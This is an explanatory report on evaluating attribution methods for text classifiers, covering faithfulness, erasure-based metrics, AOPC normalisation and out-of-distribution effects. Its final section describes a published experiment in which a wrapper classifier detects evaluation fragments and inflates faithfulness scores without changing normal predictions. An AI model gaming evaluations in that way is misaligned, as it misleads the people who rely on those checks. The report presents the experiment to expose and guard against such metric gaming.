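# How to compare explanation methods for text classifiers fairly

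## What a comparison of explanation methods sets out to show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email. Explanation methods are meant to show which words led to the classifier's answer, usually by giving every word a score and colouring the text accordingly. Many such methods exist, and they often give different explanations for the same answer.

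In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four explanation methods to a classifier built on the language model BERT, using one sentence from SST2, a collection of short film-review sentences. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, Gradient×Input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle of the range. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate particular names with a label could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supported that suspicion or counted against it.

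The methods conflict partly because they measure different things. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word, but not in which direction. Gradient×Input and LIME give signed scores, so they can rank a word last because it counts heavily against the answer. But integrated gradients also gives signed scores, and it disagreed with both Gradient×Input and LIME, so sign cannot explain all of the conflict.

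The example is not unusual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that covered six methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each method rests on its own mathematical assumptions about what importance is. They have a point, but most methods are said to show which words were most relevant to the prediction, and a developer looking for a fault wants to know exactly that. Once we fix that question, we can measure how well each method answers it, which is the purpose of a comparison.

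Explanation methods are still needed for newer systems. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits a type of model that appeared in September 2026 and answers a question about a text in a single pass, giving only probabilities. Companies use such models to route messages, check policies and sort cases by urgency. Because these models give no written reasons, users need an explanation method to learn where a probability came from.

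### From a text to a probability

A classifier first splits the text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word, and an embedding as the list of numbers (a vector) that represents the meaning of a token inside the network. From these numbers the classifier computes a single score for a category, the logit, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. A function called the sigmoid then turns the logit z into a probability between 0 and 1:

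p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the usual cutoff between yes and no. When there are more than two categories, each has its own logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a simple classifier for film reviews that doesn't use embeddings. It counts six features of the text, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. Their sample review has three positive words with a weight of 2.5 each, which add 7.5 to the logit, and two negative words with a weight of −5 each, which subtract 10. The word "no" subtracts another 1.2. Pronouns add 1.5, and the length of the review adds 2.93. With a constant of 0.1, the logit is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

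This classifier needs no explanation method, because anyone can read each feature's contribution off the sum. But a classifier built on BERT passes the embeddings through many layers, which mix each token's numbers with those of the tokens around it, and only the last step resembles the simple sum. It has no single weight for "eastwood", and the word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence, so an explanation method has to estimate the word's contribution.

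It matters whether a method explains the logit or the probability, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, a word can therefore have a large effect on the logit and almost none on the probability.

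The gradient is the slope of a function with many inputs. It is a vector with one entry per input, and each entry gives the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. To improve a classifier's weights during training, developers use the gradient of its error with respect to those weights. Explanation methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, which measures how much the logit or the probability would move after a tiny change to the numbers that represent "eastwood".

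### Attributions

An attribution is a list of scores, one per word or token of the input, meant to say how much each contributed to the classifier's output. Three families of methods produce such lists:

- Gradient methods take the gradient at each token's embedding and reduce it to one score; the gradient norm, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients all work this way.
- Attention methods take their scores from the attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token's representation in a network like BERT draws on every other token.
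- Word-removal methods delete or replace words and score them by the change in the output, as LIME does when it fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many randomly thinned copies of the text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program trained on explanations written by people will learn to produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training ties them to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two qualities is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will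 reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses the distinction.

Many papers have nonetheless tested explanations by comparing them with highlights, the words that human annotators marked as important. This comparison measures plausibility but cannot measure faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on the wrong words. Bastings and colleagues cite work on BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, which largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". If a review praised "a warm, funny film with a superb cast" and ended with that rating, an annotator would mark "warm", "funny" and "superb". An attribution that gave the rating the most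 weight would describe the classifier correctly but score badly against the highlights, while one that picked out the adjectives would score well and hide the fault. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar fault in toxicity classifiers, some of which flag harmless sentences that merely mention women, blind people or gay people.

An accurate classifier may not use the same evidence as people do. Ratings are excellent evidence in the reviews that contain them, so a classifier can do well on a standard test set by relying on them. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method should work for wrong answers as well as right ones, which rules out any test that assumes the classifier did what it should have.

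They also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users, and illustrate this with an invented system. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

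Plausibility and faithfulness can also differ in practice. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared eight methods on classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured plausibility against human highlights. To test faithfulness, they gave the classifier translations of the same sentence and checked whether a method gave similar scores to matching words. Different methods scored best on the two tests. Consistency across translations is only one aspect of faithfulness, since a method could be consistently wrong, but the result is a good reason not to use one kind of score as a substitute for the other.

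### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against sorting methods into the faithful and the unfaithful. A list of scores is far simpler than the computation it summarises, so it must leave something out, and for some inputs it will misrepresent that computation. For example, leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of deleting that word alone. Suppose a medical note contains two warning signs, either of which is enough for the classifier to answer "immediate". Deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a score near zero even though the answer depends on them. Delaunay calls this a known weakness of the method.

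Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always be able to find some counterexample to any method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition. An attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a set of permitted changes to the input, and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle changes of that kind. For example, if an attribution implies that removing "superb" will lower the probability by 0.30, and the measured fall is 0.22, the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.10 but fails with one of 0.05. The training condition is hard to meet because few classifiers were trained on reviews with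 half their words missing.

Nobody can check an attribution directly against the classifier's true reasoning, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute. Erasure tests remove words in order of their attribution scores and record how the output changes, usually as two numbers called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Other tests plant an artificial rule in the training data, so the experimenter knows in advance which words matter.

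### Two meanings of "baseline"

In papers on explanation methods, "baseline" can mean either a rival method to compare a new one with or a neutral input that stands for missing information. Integrated gradients needs a neutral input because it measures how the output changes between that input and the real one. Bastings and colleagues use the word both ways, for random scores as a rival and for the zeros or mask tokens from which integrated gradients starts. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) uses it for the neutral replacement of a removed word.

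"We tried several baselines" could mean several rival methods or several settings of one rival. This report calls a rival method a "comparison method" and the neutral input a "reference input". The two are easy to mix up because a comparison method often has its own reference input, and a poor choice of reference input can make a good comparison method look weak.

### What a comparison consists of

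A comparison has five parts: a classifier, some data, the methods, a test and an estimate of uncertainty. Changing any of them can change the result.

The results of a comparison depend on the classifier and the data. Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm was very good at finding planted words in BERT but much less reliable in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. Gradient×Input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. The classifier also limits which methods can be compared, since gradient methods need access to the model's weights, which commercial services often withhold. Most methods did worse on longer texts, and IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as SST2 sentences.

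A method's name does not fully identify it. Zaman and Belinkov multiplied the gradient by the input, then reduced the resulting numbers for each token to a single score. The method scored 0.06 on their translation test when they averaged the numbers and 0.72, the best result of all, when they took the length of the vector. A new method could easily have beaten "the gradient method" in a paper that included only the averaged version. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes the related point that a claim that a model's explanations are stable is incomplete without the name of the attribution method, much as a claim of statistical significance is incomplete without the name of the test.

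The test defines what counts as success, but a difference in scores has to be judged against the uncertainty in those scores. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one classifier may beat another by 0.04 on a test set only because of the particular examples in it. Results can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Zaman and Belinkov trained each of their models three times, whereas Bastings and colleagues report results from a single run.

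A paper that compares explanation methods can make claims of different strength. The weakest is that a method does better than a random ranking of the same words. A stronger claim is that it does better than another specific method, and the strongest is that it is the best method available.

These claims can differ greatly. In one experiment, Bastings and colleagues inserted a special token that decided the label into SST2 sentences, which are about 20 tokens long. A random ranking would put that token first roughly one time in twenty. Gradient×Input did so for BERT in 29% of cases, far better than chance. If a new method reached 60%, a paper could truthfully report that it finds the token twice as often as Gradient×Input. Readers who saw only that comparison might think it was the best method to date, even though the older, simpler gradient norm reached 99% in the same experiment. To claim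 that a method is the best available, a paper has to include the strongest known rivals, each in a configuration that suits the classifier. Even then, the claim covers only the classifiers, data and tests that the paper used.

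## Measuring faithfulness by removing words

If a classifier relied on certain words, taking those words away should change its output. Erasure tests, the most common automatic tests of faithfulness, apply this idea to an attribution in four steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by their attribution scores, highest first.
2. Remove a fixed share of them from the top, such as the first 20%.
3. Run the classifier again on what is left.
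4. Record how far the score for its original answer has fallen.

The experimenter averages the drops over the texts in a test set and repeats the procedure for each explanation method. Nobody has to mark the important words by hand, and the test works without access to the classifier's weights. It does need a replacement operator, which is the rule for what replaces a removed word: nothing, a mask token, or text from another example. Whatever the rule, the classifier reads out-of-distribution inputs, which are texts unlike any in its training data, and this can inflate the scores.

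### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores are the ones that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted answer on the full text x, and let r be the top-ranked words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better.

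Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word film review a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and an attribution ranks "superb" and "funny" highest. If removing those two words lowers the probability to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. The attribution does well on both measures because the prediction depended mostly on these two words.

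Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after losing the words the attribution marked as important, which is a bad sign for the attribution. Negative sufficiency means that the rest of the text lowered the classifier's confidence. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a film review in which the classifier gave the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the whole sentence.

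The evaluator also has to choose how many words count as top-ranked. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the passages that human annotators marked. They also propose averaging scores over five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For comparison, they ran the same test on random rankings and averaged ten runs. The table gives their averaged scores for three datasets, all with a BERT-based classifier. FEVER is a fact-checking task, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

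| Ranking | Film reviews: comp. | Film reviews: suff. | FEVER: comp. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on all three datasets, but readers need the random row to make sense of the other numbers. Attention was no better than chance on FEVER, where it and a random ranking both had a sufficiency of 0.122. LIME was clearly better than chance on e-SNLI, where it got 0.389 and a random ranking got 0.487, even though 0.389 looks far worse than attention's 0.122.

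### Averaging over cut-offs

The choice of cut-off can decide which method wins. Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" goes up by 0.4 if the review contains "warm", and by 0.6 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and that a review contains all three words. One attribution ranks them "warm", "superb", "brilliant". Removing the first word lowers the score by 0.4, and removing the second as well lowers it no further, because "brilliant" is enough to keep the 0.6. Another attribution ranks them "superb", "brilliant", "warm". Removing the first word leaves the score unchanged, and removing the first two lowers it by 0.6. The first ranking therefore wins at a cut-off of one word but loses at a cut-off of two.

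The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues proposed in 2016 for image classifiers, avoids the choice by averaging over many cut-offs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use every possible one. For a classifier f and a text x of N words, their formula is:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the removal order)]

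In the example, the ranking that starts with "warm" has falls of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.60. The other ranking has falls of 0, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.53.

Removing the highest-ranked words measures comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-ranked words measures sufficiency. ERASER defines sufficiency by keeping only the highest-ranked words, which is the same as removing the lowest-ranked ones.

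DeYoung and colleagues also call their five-step average AOPC, although it stops at half the text. Five steps take much less computation than thousands for a long document, and texts in their longest dataset average 4,761 tokens. But the small cut-offs are of little use for short texts, since 1% of an e-SNLI example of about 16 tokens is less than one token. Their formula also includes a step 0, before any text is removed, and so divides by six. Since the fall at that step is zero, comprehensiveness comes out one sixth lower than a plain average of the five falls.

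### Perfect explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues use two tiny classifiers to show that even an exactly correct explanation can score well or badly. Each classifier reads four features, which we can think of as words that are present (1) or absent (0), and adds up their weights:

A(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

B(x) = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both classifiers output 1.0 when all four words are present. Each classifier adds up the weights of the words present, so each word contributes exactly its weight, and the list of weights is a perfect attribution. To compute comprehensiveness, we remove the words from heaviest to lightest and record the total drop in output after each step.

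| Step | Word removed from A | Total fall for A | Word removed from B | Total fall for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₄ (0.4) | 0.4 | x₃ (0.7) | 0.7 |
| 2 | x₂ (0.3) | 0.7 | x₄ (0.2) | 0.9 |
| 3 | x₁ (0.2) | 0.9 | x₂ (0.1) | 1.0 |
| 4 | x₃ (0.1) | 1.0 | x₁ (0.0) | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | | 0.90 |

For sufficiency, we remove the lightest words first:

| Step | Word removed from A | Total fall for A | Word removed from B | Total fall for B |
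|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₃ (0.1) | 0.1 | x₁ (0.0) | 0.0 |
| 2 | x₁ (0.2) | 0.3 | x₂ (0.1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | x₂ (0.3) | 0.6 | x₄ (0.2) | 0.3 |
| 4 | x₄ (0.4) | 1.0 | x₃ (0.7) | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.35 |

B does better on both scores, although neither explanation contains an error. B depends mostly on one word, so its output drops sharply when that word is removed, while A relies on its words more evenly. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be a desirable property of a classifier, but argue that it should have its own measure and should not affect an explanation's score.

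A flawed explanation can even score higher than a correct one. Suppose an attribution for B swaps the two heaviest words, so that we remove x₄ before x₃. The falls are then 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775, compared with 0.75 for the perfect explanation for A.

The scores also depend on how a classifier combines words. Edin and colleagues give two more examples:

C(x) = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

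D(x) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

In C, as in the medical note with two warning signs, removing any single word has no effect, so the best ordering has falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. In D, removing one word of a pair cancels the whole pair, so the best ordering has falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925. The worst ordering for D averages 0.65, so any attribution for D, even a random one, gets higher comprehensiveness than the best possible attribution for C.

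A raw score therefore depends on both the classifier and the explanation, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

### Normalising the scores

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering of the words could achieve for a given classifier and text. They then rescale the actual score to that range:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

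The range is 0.50 to 0.75 for A and 0.35 to 0.90 for B. The perfect attributions for both now score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, as they should. The flawed attribution for B scores (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77.

The difficulty is finding the two limits. An exhaustive search tries every ordering, which is easy for four words (24 orderings) but not for twelve (about 479 million). Edin and colleagues ran it only on texts of up to 12 features. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising:

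1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each ordering in the beam by every word it does not yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on each resulting text and add the fall to that ordering's running total.
4. Keep the B orderings with the highest totals, where B is the beam size, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the orderings contain all the words.

This estimates the highest AOPC, and a second run that keeps the lowest totals estimates the lowest. The search can miss the true extremes because it skips most orderings. Edin and colleagues choose a beam size by starting at 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the estimates.

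Ordinary AOPC takes N runs of the classifier for a text of N words, whereas beam search takes on the order of B × N², where B is the beam size. With B = 5, that is about 50,000 runs for a text of 100 words. With BERT on an A100 data-centre chip, this took around one minute, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A thousand texts of that length would take about a week on one chip. But the limits it finds depend only on the classifier and the text, so each text needs only one search, however many explanation methods are compared.

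A beam size of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of short news items, needed 1,000. At that size, an item of the median length, 37 words, requires about 1.4 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text requires with a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these items matter only in combination, and that a narrow beam therefore discards the right ordering too early, but they have not tested this.

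### How far normalisation changed the rankings

To see whether the problem also affects real classifiers, Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. They used five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST2 for review sentiment, AG-News for news topics, and SNLI for whether one sentence follows from another. The eight explanation methods were attention, DecompX (which tracks each token's contribution through all the layers), Gradient×Input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion of single words.

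The highest possible AOPC varied widely between models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings before and after normalisation. Without ties, the correlation is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so 1 means an unchanged ranking.

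| Dataset | Ranking of models: comp. | Ranking of models: suff. | Ranking of methods: comp. | Ranking of methods: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of models changed considerably in some cases. The 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG-News means that more than a third of the pairs of models switched order. Only three of the twelve models were trained on AG-News and three on SNLI, so a single switch has a large effect on those datasets, but that doesn't explain the low sufficiency figures for Yelp and SST2. Sufficiency on SNLI is the only case where the order of the models stayed the same but the order of the methods changed.

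Within one model, the ranking of methods stayed nearly the same after normalisation, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. For a single text, normalisation subtracts one number from every method's score and divides the results by another, so it cannot change the methods' order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because texts with a narrow range between their limits count for more after rescaling. Two methods with close average scores may then switch places. Edin and colleagues say they tested too few models and datasets to rule out that some comparisons within one model need normalising.

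Even after normalisation, some models looked easier to explain than others. On Yelp, DecompX reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB, but only 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues think the explanation methods may rest on assumptions that fit the RoBERTa model badly, such as that words act independently.

### What raw scores can compare

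Raw scores are good enough for ranking explanation methods on one classifier and one dataset, if all methods are tested with the same replacement operator and cut-offs. Comparing classifiers, or judging whether a single score is high or low, takes more than raw scores.

This matters most for papers that propose a new way of training classifiers and report that it makes explanations more faithful. Such a paper compares two different classifiers, even if they share the same architecture and training data. According to Edin and colleagues, changing the random seed used in training is enough to change the limits of AOPC. They found eleven studies from leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and think the conclusions may need to be re-examined.

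Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of highlights made by people, so the selected words were the same for every classifier. The average scores for each dataset were positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. This difference can only come from the classifiers. Kamp and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear what counts as high or low sufficiency in absolute terms.

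Researchers still compare raw scores across models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. They conclude that this pruning often makes explanations less faithful, but they also note that it lowers the models' confidence, which by itself tends to lower both scores. Some of their results are hard to interpret as evidence about the explanations. When Llama-3 lost 16 layers, its accuracy on SST2 fell from 78% to 49%, which is about chance. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.105 to 0.238, which would normally count as an improvement, while its sufficiency worsened from 0.097 to 0.248. Normalised scores would at least show how much of the change came from shifts in the scores' limits.

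Switching to another test may not solve the problem. Some papers count how many words they must remove before the classifier changes its answer, but this also makes a classifier that relies on few words look better explained. Another test, sensitivity-n, requires the attribution scores of any n words to add up to the change in the classifier's output when those words are removed. No attribution can meet this requirement for every n if either of two words is enough for the answer. Removing one of them changes nothing, so each must score 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so their scores must add up to 1.

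### Variants in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these scores but often alter them, so it is easy to misread whether higher or lower is better. *DePass* (2025) reports sufficiency as the confidence that remains when the model sees only the top-ranked words, so higher is better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the remaining probability for both tests under new names. Lower is better for "disruption", which removes the top-ranked words, and higher is better for "recovery", which keeps only those words. On IMDB reviews, the paper's method scored 69.3 on disruption and 99.5 on recovery, compared with 84.4 and 85.9 for a random ranking. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of AOPC, so more negative values are better.

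Papers also differ in how they measure the fall in probability. Tropeano and colleagues use the plain fall, as in ERASER. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall by the original probability, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the fall in the logarithm of the probability. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.49 for one text and from 0.10 to 0.05 for another, the plain falls are 0.49 and 0.05, so the confident prediction counts almost ten times as much in the average. Both texts have a relative fall of 0.5 and a logarithmic fall of 0.69. A method that does well on uncertain predictions could therefore score below another method under the ERASER definition but above it under either of the others.

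The cut-offs vary just as much. Tropeano and colleagues use the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, while Liu and colleagues use 5%, 10% and 20%. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* removes one to five tokens from short texts and 1% to 5% from long ones, partly because keeping only the top-ranked tokens could otherwise leave the model with almost no input.

*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents as both text and images, removes features in descending, ascending and random order. It also reports the area between the descending and ascending curves, which amounts to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This difference does not make classifiers comparable, because the perfect explanations of A and B would still score 0.25 and 0.55.

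The name of a metric can be misleading. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) reports "NAOPC" for six language models and cites Edin and colleagues for it. But it describes the metric as the average fall in the model's score over the deletion steps, which is ordinary AOPC, and mentions no rescaling between a lowest and a highest value. If that description is accurate, the figures can be used to rank explanation methods within each model, but not to tell which model is easier to explain.

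## When removing words misleads, and how to correct for it

Erasure tests run the classifier on texts that nobody would write. If we delete the four top-ranked words from "a warm, funny film with a superb cast", we may be left with "a film with a", and a classifier trained on whole reviews will still output a probability for that fragment. Suppose its confidence in "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. It may have fallen because the missing words were the evidence for the answer, or because the fragment is so unlike the training data that removing any four words would have lowered it.

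Comparing a method with a random ranking partly controls for the effect of gaps, because removing the same number of words at random leaves just as many. But two rankings can leave texts that are strange in different ways. A method that picks prepositions and commas breaks a sentence's grammar, and the classifier may lose confidence for that reason alone.

### Why the classifier's answers to fragments matter

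Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 for image classifiers. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that there is a problem but think it needs a better argument. They say that for a particular trained classifier, the cause of a fall in confidence is unambiguous, because replacing some words changed the output. If fragments had been normal inputs, the classifier would have been trained on different data and would therefore be a different classifier.

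Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show how the classifier learned to use words as evidence, but its output for an out-of-distribution input depends heavily on unrelated things, such as the random initial weights. They call explanations based on these outputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey.

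One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To test an explanation, we replace the word with a mask token and compare the classifier's outputs for the two. The training data never contained a lone mask token, so the output for it depends largely on chance. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb".

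### Training on randomly masked text

Hase and colleagues propose to make fragments a normal part of the training data:

1. For every text in a training batch, add a copy with the same label.
2. In the copy, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and replace the rest.
3. Train on the doubled batch as usual.

They use random gaps because computing real explanations during training would be far too slow. Using random gaps also prevents the methods under comparison from influencing the classifier.

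The remedy lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and required extra computation for the doubled batches, but it improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It has to be applied before the comparison, so it cannot help someone who must explain a classifier already in use. Hase and colleagues also concede that it may not remove the influence of chance completely.

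The explanation methods' scores changed a lot. The table shows comprehensiveness scores for LIME and integrated gradients, both with ordinary BERT classifiers and with BERT classifiers trained on masked copies.

| Dataset | Ordinary: LIME | Ordinary: integrated gradients | Gap | Masked training: LIME | Masked training: integrated gradients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
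| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

LIME stayed ahead on all five datasets, but its lead shrank by 30% to 50%. Part of this drop may only reflect a narrower range of possible scores, since these are different classifiers. Some pairs of methods switched places. On SNLI, Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always determines the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME with the ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20) but worse sufficiency after masked training (0.31 against 0.27).

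*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a similar procedure for RoBERTa that did not reduce accuracy on any of 16 datasets. It adds a statistical test of whether masked texts have become normal inputs for the classifier, which is worth running before relying on the remedy.

### A classifier built to pass the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far the scores can rise when somebody sets out to raise them. They relied on the fact that a text with missing words is easy to recognise. Their method puts a wrapper around an ordinary classifier:

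1. Choose a classifier and an explanation method, and take the top 10% of tokens as the highlights.
2. Train a second BERT model, the case detector, to tell apart complete texts, texts reduced to their highlights, and texts without their highlights. In the last two cases it must also identify the label that the highlights were meant to explain.
3. If the input is a complete text, return the original classifier's answer.
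4. If the input consists only of highlights for "positive", return "positive" with a probability of 1.
5. If the input is a text without its highlights for "positive", return "positive" with a probability of 0.

On complete texts, the wrapped classifier gives the same predictions as before and the explanations stay the same. Only its answers to fragments change. The table gives the results on film reviews, with sufficiency in the ERASER form, where lower is better. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign.)

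| Highlights | Comp. before | Comp. after | Suff. before | Suff. after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness had much more room to improve than sufficiency. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed, and the wrapper cut this to 1.6%. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words.

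The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 on the film reviews with and without the wrapper. On two other datasets, MultiRC and FEVER, it fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some complete texts for fragments. The paper prints the same four numbers for random highlights on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one of those rows may have been copied by mistake. The finding doesn't depend on either row, since on MultiRC the comprehensiveness of random highlights rose from 0.10 to 0.75.

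The experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on behaviour that does not affect normal use. Someone can deliberately change that behaviour and thereby change the score, even for randomly chosen highlights. A high score therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful, and developers should not train a classifier to maximise it. This applies especially when researchers train a classifier together with its explanations. If the training data includes texts with the highlighted words removed, the classifier may learn to do what the wrapper does, even if nobody intended it.

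An honest comparison on one fixed classifier may still be useful despite this experiment. Wrapped random highlights (0.65) beat unwrapped LIME (0.38), but those two numbers come from different classifiers. Every row of the table has its own wrapper, because each detector learns to recognise the highlights of one method. If all the methods explain the same classifier, and nobody trained it on their highlights, no method has this advantage. The classifier's untrained reactions to fragments could still happen to suit one method better than another.

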